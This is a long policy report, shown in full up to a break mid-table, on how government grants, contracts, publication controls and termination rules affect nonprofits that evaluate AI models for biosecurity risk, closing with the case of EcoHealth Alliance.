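Charity law in England and Wales allows charities to campaign for a change in the law if the change would support their charitable purpose. They can't back a political party, and political change can't be their whole purpose. In July 2025 the government agreed a Civil Society Covenant that recognises charities' right to campaign even if they receive state funding. The covenant is not legally binding, so it offers little protection to a charity that fails to win its next grant.

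### The EU's dispute over paid lobbying

The EU has openly paid some nonprofits to take part in policy debates. Its environment programme, LIFE, has given about €15 million a year in operating grants to some 30 environmental groups. Each group attached a work plan to its grant agreement, and some plans included lobbying members of the European Parliament on particular laws.

In May 2024 the Commission issued guidance that described such plans as a risk to the EU's reputation. Later that year it told groups with LIFE grants that they could no longer use the money to lobby EU institutions, though they could still lobby with other funds.

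The dispute became public in January 2025, when members of the centre-right European People's Party accused the Commission of paying activists to promote its environmental policies. The budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, told Parliament that it had been inappropriate for some departments to sign agreements obliging groups to lobby its members. The groups replied that they had written the plans themselves and that public money helped them compete with far richer industry lobbies.

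On 31 March, Parliament's environment committee rejected a motion against the funding by one vote. The next day the Commission acknowledged that some plans had included "undue lobbying activities". A week later, the European Court of Auditors reported that the EU had no reliable overview of its funding for NGOs and did not clearly disclose which lobbying it had paid for.

Both sides had a point, since a small group can't easily follow years of negotiations in Brussels without steady funding, but the Commission shouldn't pay others to put pressure on the Parliament that supervises it. The dispute makes operating grants less useful to AI-biosecurity nonprofits because they are the closest thing the EU offers to unrestricted funding. The dispute matters less for the FAR.AI consortium, which has a contract for specified work and advice to the AI Office.

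### Does public money silence the organisations that receive it?

Philanthropy Roundtable, which represents conservative and free-market donors, argues that nonprofits that rely on public money risk becoming "bureaucratic arms of the state". Chaves and colleagues, whose study is the best-known test of this idea, identified several ways in which public money could discourage political activity. For example, leaders may fear losing their funding if they criticize the government, and paperwork may take up time that staff once spent on advocacy.

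Leaders may also misunderstand the law. In a survey of larger nonprofits in 2000, 68% of executives wrongly believed that an organisation with government funding could not lobby at all. Officials can encourage this mistake. In 2003, while Congress was debating the future of Head Start, a preschool programme, a federal official warned its providers about legal limits on their political activities. The providers' association replied that providers could say what they liked to Congress as long as they didn't use federal money.

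Public money can also encourage political activity. A funded organisation has a reason to defend its budget, and an agency that depends on a nonprofit's services may hesitate to punish it. Chaves and colleagues could not measure these effects separately, so they tested whether government funding increased or reduced political activity overall.

Their first data set came from interviews with leaders of 1,236 American religious congregations in 1998. About 3% of the congregations received government money for social services. Of these, 59% had taken part in at least one of eight political activities, such as lobbying or registering voters, compared with 41% of congregations without such funding. After the researchers controlled for differences such as size, religious tradition and involvement in the community, funded congregations were still more likely to take part in each of the eight activities,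 and the difference was statistically significant for four. The odds of organising or joining a demonstration were about 3.5 times as high for funded congregations.

The second data set followed 229 nonprofits in Minneapolis–St. Paul from 1980 to 1994, when 156 remained. The table shows the share that lobbied in each period.

| Period | Received public money at the start | Did not |
|---|---|---|
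| 1980–1984 | 35% | 13% |
| 1984–1988 | 33% | 16% |
| 1988–1992 | 25% | 20% |
| 1992–1994 | 40% | 17% |

The researchers controlled for each nonprofit's size, age, field and, where possible, earlier lobbying. They measured public funding in three ways over the four periods, which gave 12 results. Three were significantly positive, and the other nine were not significant. They also checked whether lobbying had brought in the money, rather than the reverse, and found only weak evidence that it had.

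Later research mostly agrees. *Fear the Government?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 38 studies, found a slight positive association between government funding and advocacy. Kim, Macindoe and Faulk (2025), in *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, sorted 19 kinds of policy work into three groups, one of which was putting adversarial pressure on government. Nonprofits that got a larger share of their income from government did more of all three.

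Evidence from Brussels is less reassuring, since NGOs on the EU's lobbying register that get more of their budget from governments spend substantially less on lobbying. This need not contradict the American results. Chaves and colleagues mostly recorded whether an organisation lobbied at all, so they could have missed organisations that lobbied less but didn't stop. They argue that a general decline would have made some organisations stop lobbying, which is plausible but doesn't rule out a modest decline.

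What nonprofits lobby for also matters, but the American data did not show this. An evaluator that asks Congress for a bigger NIST testing budget would count as politically active, even if it never dared to criticise NIST's tests. Chaves and colleagues reply that self-interest and public interest are hard to separate, because more funding for a charity can mean more meals or beds for the people it serves. That argument is good for a homeless shelter, but less convincing for an organisation whose value depends on its willingness to criticise the government.

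An AI-biosecurity nonprofit that replaced its main donor with government contracts might also depend on government far more than most organisations in the study did. Only seven of the congregations got more than 10% of their income from government. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, 15–20% of the nonprofits got more than two-thirds of their income from it. The researchers found no consistent sign that the effect changed as dependence grew, but acknowledged that they may have had too few heavily dependent organisations to detect a change.

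The political climate has also changed since then. In a February 2025 Communications Network survey of 340 communications staff at nonprofits and foundations, 63% feared retaliation or loss of funding because of their advocacy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fearing Retaliation, Loss of Funding, Many Nonprofits Stay Quiet on Trump* (2025). Nonprofit Quarterly described some organisations as "frantically modifying" their public presence. LeadingAge Ohio's *Some Nonprofits Are Self-censoring in Wake of Governmental Actions* (2025) reports that some federal grantees removed website language that might anger the administration, apparently before anyone told them to.

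These reports show that fear is common and that some groups have acted on it. But none of them compares federal grantees with similar nonprofits that take no federal money, so it's unclear how much of the silence comes from government funding. The survey also included foundations, and groups without a grant may still fear an investigation or the loss of their tax status. Biosecurity is less partisan than immigration or diversity, so its advocates may have less to fear unless they criticise an agency that pays them.

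## Who decides whether the results can be published?

A foundation usually lets a nonprofit decide what to publish, but a government agency may insist on approving each release and can sometimes classify the results. The nonprofit has the most influence before it signs, because who controls publication depends mostly on the type of award and its clauses.

### Five levels of restriction

| Level | Effect on publication | Who decides |
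|---|---|---|
| Open research | The nonprofit can publish without asking | The nonprofit |
| Prior review | The sponsor sees a draft before release | The nonprofit, if the sponsor may only comment; the sponsor, if it must approve |
| Controlled unclassified information | Only people with a lawful government purpose may see it | The agency, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy allows the control |
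| Export control | The nonprofit may need a licence to share certain technology with foreigners | Usually the Commerce or State Department |
| Classification | Only people with clearance and a need to know may see it | An official with authority to classify |

An agency can apply several of these restrictions to the same project.

Officials can treat a report as controlled unclassified information only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits the control. That condition is part of the definition in the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), a July update to its procurement rules. But the category can include information that a nonprofit produces on the government's behalf. The defence rules cover restricted information that a contractor develops during a contract, as well as documents that the department provides.

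### How an award can bring research under the classification rules

The source of the money matters most for classification. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), still the basis for classifying information, applies only to information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced "by or for" it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and the official classifying it must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that its release could cause.

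Suppose a nonprofit finds that a new AI model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. If a foundation paid for the study, the classification order would generally not apply. Officials could ask the nonprofit to keep the finding quiet, but couldn't classify it. If an agency had commissioned the same study under a contract, an official could classify the finding because the nonprofit would have produced it for the government. It would easily fit the category covering the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.

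Grants are less clear-cut, because the government is supporting the work rather than buying it. But under the order, a grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and promptly send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The US government can restrict publication of some privately funded research. US law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret no matter who produces it, and the government can order that a private patent application be kept secret. Neither power is likely to affect a biological evaluation.

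Officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new and damaging. This could matter for AI evaluations, because a table showing which models can help with each step of making a pathogen might be useful to an attacker, even though a single test score reveals little.

Information normally stays classified for 10 years, and officials can extend this to 25. Key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay classified for longer. Even after 10 years, most AI test results would be useless to the public, because developers would have replaced the models long before then.

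The order bars officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they should leave it unclassified. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", but a study of whether AI can help people make biological weapons is plainly related.

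People authorised to hold classified information can challenge a classification decision and appeal to an interagency panel. This may not help a small nonprofit, because its staff could lack the clearance to keep their own results.

### The 1985 policy on fundamental research

The main protection for open science is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. Officials had considered tighter control of university research because Soviet-bloc countries were trying to acquire American technology. But a National Academy of Sciences study found that open scientific communication contributed little to the transfer of technology to those countries.

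The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, if national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the work rather than impose a lesser restriction. The agency should decide whether to classify before it makes the award, which lets researchers decline the money. It should also review its awards periodically, so an early decision can change.

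NSDD-189 would protect some of AI-biosecurity nonprofits' work better than the rest. A study designed for publication, on how students use AI in a laboratory, should qualify as fundamental research. A private set of test questions for a regulator probably would not, because the regulator is buying a tool for its own use. The policy also refers to research at "colleges, universities and laboratories", so a nonprofit that does laboratory research has a reasonable claim to be included, but a policy group has a weaker one.

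NSDD-189 has an exception for restrictions in US statutes. Soon after Reagan signed it, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. COGR, an association of research universities, later described how Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites and their data, from the Commerce Department's export controls to the State Department's stricter ones. Congress could do something similar for biological data or AI models, and NSDD-189 would not prevent it.

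### The approval clause in defence contracts

A standard contract clause is more likely than a classification order to restrict what a nonprofit working for DTRA or DARPA can publish. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Information* (2016) bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any related program, without written approval. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release and explain what it wants to release, where and why.

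The July 2026 rules still require this clause in contracts that will involve unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". Once the clause is in a contract, it covers harmless information too. A nonprofit would need approval to describe its contract work in a newspaper article about DNA screening, even if private money paid for the article. It could still argue for screening without approval if it didn't mention the work.

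The clause sets a deadline for the contractor's request but none for the government's answer, and it does not list acceptable reasons for refusing. The paperwork is light, at about three hours per request. About 280 contractors make around 415 requests a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again*. These figures do not include the number of refusals.

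Contractors do not need approval to release information that is already public. The Department of Defense (2013) also revised the clause to exempt fundamental research. For a project to qualify, the contractor and the agency must define it as fundamental research, and the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, must confirm this in writing. The project can't involve any restricted defence information.

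The clause also applies to subcontractors, who must send their requests through the lead contractor. A nonprofit that teaches laboratories about DNA screening under Battelle's STEP 2.0 contract could therefore need two organisations to act before it could publish a paper on the results. A DTRA research grant would usually be a better choice for a nonprofit that wants to publish, because the clause applies to contracts.

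### Export controls and foreign staff

Export controls apply no matter who pays for the research. They cover certain pathogens, equipment and technical knowledge. If an American nonprofit shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, even if the employee works in Boston. Permanent US residents are exempt.

Most researchers in this field rarely have to think about export controls, because the controls do not apply to published information or to the results of fundamental research. But researchers can lose the fundamental research exemption by accepting restrictions on publication. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that research no longer counts as fundamental if the sponsor limits who may see the results or whether foreign nationals can take part.

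An award can therefore create an export-control problem. A nonprofit that agrees to let an agency block publication may have to check whether the project involves controlled technology. Losing the exemption doesn't make ordinary biology controlled, but if the project does involve controlled technology, a foreign virologist on the team might need a licence, depending on the technology and the virologist's nationality.

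Louisiana Tech University (2019) gives its staff a checklist for spotting such terms. The warning signs include:

- a ban on foreign staff, or a requirement for the sponsor to approve them
- export or security restrictions that go beyond a simple promise to obey the law
- a right for the sponsor to treat the results as a trade secret

The university warns that a single yes may be enough to lose the exemption, and advises staff to negotiate different wording where possible. For example, a partner in a larger project can try to show that its part is fundamental research. A small nonprofit also has good reason to negotiate, because it may have only one or two people who can do a particular job. A contract that excludes one of them could delay the project even if the nonprofit never planned to publish.

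### What the AI institutes' purchases allow

The European Commission's tender for AI safety work, which includes the biological lot that FAR.AI's group won, has the clearest secrecy term. The Commission wants suppliers to develop evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". This makes sense for a regulator, because a developer that obtained the test questions could train its models to pass.

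The tender notice applies the phrase to new tools but not to the workshops, risk scenarios or standard procedure that suppliers must also produce. SecureBio and its partners may therefore be able to publish some of their general methods, but the notice does not give them a right to do so.

Privacy also costs the supplier money. The Commission's standard service contracts usually give the EU ownership of new results, while the supplier keeps what it already owned and licenses it to the EU. Under those terms, SecureBio would still own the Virology Capabilities Test, but it probably couldn't sell NIST a new set of private questions it had written for the Commission. It would have to write another set or persuade the Commission to share.

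NIST did not mention publication in its public notice for chemical and biological evaluations, and left the terms to a separate document. US civilian agencies commonly use one of two standard clauses. One generally lets a contractor publish the data it produces, while the other, meant for work that the government wants to control, requires written permission. A nonprofit should find out which clause applies before it bids, since that could determine whether it can publish a paper from the project.

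Classified work looks less likely at the NIST AI centre than at a defence agency. The centre's job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks including biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But NIST announced in May 2026 that its new agreements with AI developers also support testing in classified environments. Developers often give the centre models with some or all of their safeguards removed. A nonprofit that helps to test such a model should expect both the developer and the government to want a say in what it publishes.

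The UK government's model grant agreement normally lets the recipient own its results and gives the government a licence to use them. If UK AISI's grants follow this model, they should be better than the Commission's contract for a nonprofit that wants to publish. Owning the results doesn't guarantee permission to publish them, so an applicant should still look for confidentiality and review clauses.

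### When officials tried to hold results back

The best-known dispute over government-funded biology began in 2011. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a board of outside experts that advises the US government recommended that the two journals considering the papers publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

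The board could only advise, and the government did not classify the work. The researchers revised their papers, and in March 2012 the board supported publishing both, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared within about three months. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the final version to the journal, and he got one under protest.

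NSDD-189 worked much as its supporters would have hoped. The dispute delayed the papers by several months, but readers eventually got the methods as well as the conclusions. That may not have been a good outcome, since six members of the board still thought one of the papers was too dangerous to publish in full.

The closest AI case involves the government's own reports. In June 2026 officials told the NIST AI centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

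Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued in his letter that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also pointed out that the centre had warned the public about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

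The centre still published some findings. NIST later posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and joint work with UK AISI. But in August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that the centre had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If both accounts are right, officials were choosing which findings to release.

None of this involved a nonprofit's biology results. But the centre buys tests from nonprofits, and a pause on its reports could keep the test results from the public even if no one told them to stay silent.

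The June order went further on cybersecurity, telling agencies to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the definition to come from the classified process. Even the developers will receive results only when officials consider it appropriate.

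The process does not cover biology. If the government adopted a similar process for biological risks, a nonprofit without clearance could still sell test questions to an agency, but might never learn how the agency used them or what score it considered dangerous.

### What changes when the government keeps the secret

AI-biosecurity nonprofits already withhold some of their work. Evaluators keep their test questions private, and biosecurity researchers leave out details that could help someone cause harm. A government sponsor would often want to withhold the same material.

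Officials may be better judges of some risks than nonprofits, because they can see intelligence about who is trying to build biological weapons and what those people lack. Nonprofits have an incentive to publish alarming results, which attract attention and donations. If a nonprofit publishes something dangerous by mistake, it can't take the information back.

The main difference appears when the nonprofit and the agency disagree. A nonprofit that controls its own test can release old questions after it has replaced them, publish the scores alone, or share everything with a critic it trusts. Under an approval clause, it may need permission for each of these. The agency might refuse because the information is dangerous or because it wants to avoid criticism of its own testing. The classification order forbids officials to classify information to avoid criticism, but the defence approval clause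 has no equivalent rule.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. A virology test may have wrong answers in its key, or may compare AI models with experts who had too little time. Either mistake could make a model look more dangerous than it is, and other mistakes could hide a real danger. Outside scientists can't look for these mistakes if they see only the agency's conclusion. Letting a few independent experts examine the test confidentially would help, but the agency would still choose them.

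Unpublished work is also less useful for raising money. NIST wanted suppliers that had already evaluated frontier models, and donors like to see what an organisation has achieved. A nonprofit that spends three years on private tests may struggle to prove its skill to anyone except the agency that bought them, which makes it more dependent on that agency even if the contract pays well.

Nonprofits can reduce these problems by negotiating. The most useful term is probably a right to publish the methods and overall scores while keeping the questions private. If the agency insists on reviewing drafts, the nonprofit can ask for a fixed period, such as 30 days, in which the agency may comment but not veto. Before signing a defence contract, the nonprofit should get a written decision that the work is fundamental research.

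The nonprofit should also ask for early warning if the agency's view of the work changes. The Department of Energy's *Disclosure of information* (1994) offers a model in a clause for university research on nuclear technology. Both sides state that they don't expect the project to involve classified information, and each must promptly tell the other in writing if that expectation changes. Such a clause wouldn't stop an agency from classifying the results, but it would give the nonprofit a chance to separate the sensitive part and protect the rest of the project.

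## What happens to an award when the government's priorities change?

A US agency can end almost any contract early if it decides that doing so is in the government's interest. It can also end many grants, though the courts haven't settled when it may do so. The nonprofit normally gets paid for the work it has done, but loses the income it expected from the rest of the award.

An agency can often stop funding a nonprofit without terminating its award, which leaves the nonprofit with no decision to appeal. NIST could stop buying from SecureBio by placing no more orders, and any agency can let a grant expire without renewing it.

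### Termination for convenience

Nearly all federal contracts let the government terminate for convenience, which means it can end the work even if the contractor is not at fault. For research contracts with nonprofits, the usual terms are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Educational and Other Nonprofit Institutions)* (2016).

The contracting officer sends the nonprofit a notice of which work must stop and when. The nonprofit then cancels the related subcontracts and gives the government whatever it has produced, including unfinished work such as a half-written set of virology questions.

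The nonprofit has up to a year to claim its costs. The settlement can include reasonable cancellation charges and losses on staff commitments that the nonprofit can't cancel, as long as it tried to move those people to other work. The government can choose to pay part of the claim in the meantime. A nonprofit that misses the deadline without asking for an extension also loses its right to appeal.

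A shorter clause, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Services) (Short Form)* (2016), is much less generous because the government owes only for services the contractor provided before the termination takes effect. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 49.5* gives laundry and unreserved parking as examples of services for which the short clause may be appropriate. A nonprofit that has to hire specialists for a job should object if it finds this clause in a draft contract.

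Suppose the ten-month, $400,000 award from the earlier cash-flow example ends without warning on 30 April. The nonprofit has spent $160,000 and received $80,000. It should eventually recover the other $80,000 it spent, but it loses the remaining $240,000 of the award. If it keeps its three specialists for two more months while it looks for a new sponsor, their salaries and benefits cost another $60,000. The government probably won't cover that cost, because most American employers can dismiss staff without notice, and the nonprofit could therefore have avoided it.

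### The "agency priorities" ground in grants

Grants have traditionally been harder to end than contracts. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, lets an agency end a grant if the recipient breaks the grant's terms or agrees to stop. The agency can also end a grant under the award's own terms, which may, where the law allows, cover awards that no longer serve the programme's goals or the agency's priorities.

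An earlier, broader version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023), listed agency priorities as a separate ground for termination. The current rule treats them as part of termination under the award's terms, and requires agencies to state every termination provision "clearly and unambiguously" in those terms. A recipient can therefore argue that an agency can't end an award over changed priorities unless the award's terms allow it.

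Recipients and the government also disagree about whether the priorities that count are the agency's current ones or those it had when it made the award. If the current ones count, a new administration can end a multi-year grant by changing the agency's priorities. Otherwise, a change in priorities isn't enough to end the grant.

The Trump administration has terminated awards worth billions of dollars, often by invoking these provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the administration couldn't use a change of policy to alter the terms of existing grants and then cancel them, as Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award* reports. On 3 November the judge refused to suspend the judgment, which Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling* describes as barring terminations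 based solely on the president's current priorities. A higher court could still reverse the ruling, and it may not protect recipients who weren't part of the case.

When a grant is terminated, the recipient can still charge costs from commitments it properly made before the termination date, but not from those it made because it expected the termination, according to the rule's text in CustomsMobile's *§ 200.343*. A nonprofit that hears a rumour of termination and quickly signs a year's lease would have to pay the rent itself.

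Under the grant rules, a recipient has a clear right to object when an agency accuses it of breaking the terms, but less protection when it has done nothing wrong and no longer fits the agency's plans.

The UK government's standard grant terms also usually let a department end a grant early with written notice, so moving to Britain wouldn't avoid the problem.

### The August 2025 order on grantmaking

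On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking". It told agencies to put termination-for-convenience clauses into their discretionary grants, for which officials choose the recipients. These clauses would let an agency end a grant immediately if it no longer supported agency priorities or "the national interest". *Grant Slam* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the order as an admission that most existing grants did not allow termination for those reasons.

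The rules that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed in May 2026 to carry out the order would let an agency end a grant whenever it decides that doing so is in its own interest. The agency could judge the grant against priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination", according to Greenberg Traurig. That would largely settle the argument over which priorities count in the government's favour. Agencies would also gain a new power to suspend grants, and senior political appointees would check new awards before agencies make them.

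OMB modelled the power on government contracts, according to the legal summary *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion, New Compliance Mandates*. But a contractor can charge a profit that makes up for the risk of losing a contract, and it often has other customers. A grantee normally earns no profit on a grant and may have hired people specifically for the project.

The administration has a reasonable case for more control. Voters elect a president partly to change what the government does, and an agency that thinks a project is useless shouldn't have to fund it for four more years.

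The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that the administration has already cancelled grants over issues unrelated to their purpose, and that the rule would make this routine. Its main worry would apply under any president. If an official only has to say that a grant doesn't serve current priorities, it is very hard to show that the real reason was a grudge against the recipient.

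The order remains in force, but Congress has barred OMB from finishing the rule until 11 December 2026. In early December, none of the proposed funding bills would have extended the block, according to a campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. AIBS wants Congress to extend the block and clarify that it also covers individual agencies. Nonprofit Brief points out that agencies can still end grants under existing terms while the block lasts. A nonprofit should read the termination clause in its award, whatever happens to the rule.

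### Which court can give the money back?

In early 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began ending research grants on subjects such as diversity, gender identity, HIV and COVID-19. That June, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the terminations and the internal directives behind them were unlawful.

On 21 August 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let NIH go ahead with ending more than $783 million in grants, according to the University of Washington's *Supreme Court Rules on NIH Grant Cancellation* (2025). But it left in place the district court's ruling against the NIH directives behind the terminations, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations* (2025) explains.

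This odd result came from Justice Barrett's vote. Four justices thought the district court could hear the whole case, and four thought all of it belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling* explains that Barrett disagreed with both groups and so controlled the outcome. She sent the dispute over the ended grants to the claims court but let the district court deal with the directives. In a passage quoted in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), Barrett wrote that a challenge to a policy doesn't become a contract claim just because the policy led to terminations.

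A grantee may therefore need two lawsuits, one to overturn the policy and another to get its money. The second offers a weaker remedy because the claims court can award compensation but generally can't order an agency to restart a grant.

The Supreme Court's order was an emergency ruling, made before the case was over, but it has influenced later cases. In March 2026 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, found the administration's 2025 pause on grant payments arbitrary, but held that the district court had no authority to order the government to pay the states what it had withheld, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026). The firm warns that the claims court may not be able to repair the harm either.

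In August 2026 an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants from two Biden-era spending laws, according to *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026). The court also said that agencies couldn't be forced to pay out the grants, so a recipient can win in court and still not get its money.

Other cases have gone differently. A federal court in Illinois kept a case about more than $600 million in public health grants because the states were challenging a general directive, not asking for payment. An appeals court in Washington declined to decide which court should hear a similar dispute over environmental grants, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026). In October, First Circuit judges seemed to doubt that Harvard's fight over more than $2 billion belonged in the claims court, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs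 In Claims Court*.

The dispute at NIH has also continued. The First Circuit heard the agency's appeal in January 2026, about a week after Law360's *American Public Health Association, et al v. National Institutes of Health* reported a partial settlement. In September, 17 researchers filed a new class action over the agency's handling of research grants (Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026).

Harvard and state governments can afford years of litigation, but for a nonprofit with ten staff, legal fees could easily exceed the unpaid part of a small grant. Contractors at least have a clear process for disputes. They submit a claim to the contracting officer and can appeal to a specialised board or the claims court.

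### How priorities have moved in this field

| Date | Change | Effect on biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The White House cuts its biosecurity team | Agencies lose their central coordinators |
| February 2025 | The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Biological weapons remain a priority |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Biosecurity remains a priority |
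| August 2025 | BARDA starts to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects | The projects were worth nearly $500 million |
| Spring 2026 | The White House reopens its pandemic office | Some coordination returns |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Biosecurity remains part of the centre's job |

Both AI institutes moved from broad questions of safety towards national security. When UK AISI changed its name, ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological weapons, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary later pressed the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, to make a similar move towards defence.

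US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first name change, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as a break with regulation and censorship. CAISI would work with companies on voluntary standards, examine foreign AI systems and test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The 2026 name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), does not include the term "AI".

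These changes did little harm to biological evaluations. NIST got the approvals it had lacked and chose SecureBio and the other suppliers two months after the June name change. Scale AI's partnership with the centre continued through both changes, according to FedScoop.

AI-biosecurity nonprofits were lucky that biology counted as a security problem. Both institutes would have been less interested in a nonprofit that tested AI models for racial bias, however good its tests were. An organisation may help itself a little by describing its work differently, but a bias test still won't measure bioweapons risk.

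A government can quickly lose interest in biosecurity and then regain it, as the White House has done. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* (August 2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that about 30 people worked on the biosecurity team at the end of the Biden administration. After Trump returned, at times nobody at the White House worked solely on the subject. The administration also closed the pandemic office and broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

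The administration reopened the pandemic office after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August 2026, Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A White House official told the Post that the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing", but didn't address the staff cuts. Experts told the Post that the revival was not enough.

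DNA screening policy has been unsettled for longer. The administration cast doubt on a 2024 screening policy and promised a new version by August 2025, but had not published it a year later. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, adds that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January. This makes planning hard for a group like IBBIS, whose free software would be far more useful to DNA manufacturers if the law required them to screen.

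If a nonprofit dismisses its virologists when the White House loses interest, it can't hire them back 18 months later, because they will have taken other jobs. Someone has to pay their salaries until the funding returns, and in this field that has usually been a philanthropist.

BARDA's decision on vaccines was different because it concerned one technology. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced it in August 2025, arguing that mRNA vaccines fail to protect well against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many scientists disagreed, noting that the vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death, and that companies can quickly redesign them for a new virus. That speed is especially valuable against an engineered pathogen.

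Across the 22 projects, BARDA ended some contracts, including one with Emory University, and removed the mRNA work from others. It also rejected or cancelled proposals from companies that had not yet received an award. Without a contract, these companies presumably had to absorb the cost of preparing their proposals. BARDA let a few projects near their end finish so that the government got something for the money it had already spent.

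None of the main projects belonged to an AI-biosecurity nonprofit. But the episode suggests that pandemic preparedness work can lose government support even when the threat is serious. A nonprofit whose only government project depends on one technology could lose that project if a new minister distrusts the technology.

### EcoHealth Alliance

The clearest warning for a biosecurity nonprofit comes from EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that studied how viruses spread from wildlife to people. It lived mainly on federal money, while private donors supplied only a small part of its income. In 2020 the journalist Sam Husseini went through federal spending records and added up what each agency had given it over several years:

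- roughly $65 million from the US Agency for International Development, mostly through a project led by the University of California, Davis
- roughly $39 million from the Defense Department, most of it from DTRA
- roughly $13 million from the health department, which includes NIH

These figures show that a specialist nonprofit can run on government money for years, even though small nonprofits have rarely led the large IARPA and DTRA programmes. The risk also looks sensibly spread, since the money came from three parts of the government with different aims.

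EcoHealth lost all of this funding because of one NIH grant for research on bat coronaviruses. The grant was worth about $3.7 million between 2014 and 2020, or about 3% of the total. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, some people suspected that the virus had escaped from the institute.

On 17 April 2020 a reporter asked President Trump about the funding, and he promised to end it "very quickly". NIH terminated EcoHealth's grant a week later, telling the nonprofit that the project didn't fit the agency's goals and priorities. Seventy-seven American Nobel laureates protested. In July NIH reinstated the grant but immediately suspended it until EcoHealth met several conditions. One was to obtain a virus sample from the Wuhan institute, over which EcoHealth had little control.

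That August, NIH still gave EcoHealth a new award for other work, about $7.5 million over five years to study emerging diseases in Southeast Asia.

In January 2023 the health department's inspector general found that NIH had improperly ended EcoHealth's grant in 2020, because it had not given a valid reason or told EcoHealth how to appeal. The same audit criticised both NIH and EcoHealth for poor oversight of the research and found $89,171 in costs that EcoHealth shouldn't have charged. NIH restarted the grant that spring, three years after ending it, without any work in Wuhan.

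In May 2024 the health department suspended EcoHealth from receiving new federal funding. By then Joe Biden was president, and Democrats as well as Republicans in Congress had attacked EcoHealth's conduct. The department and EcoHealth disagreed on three main points.

| The government's case | EcoHealth's defence |
|---|---|
| EcoHealth submitted a progress report almost two years late | NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to submit |
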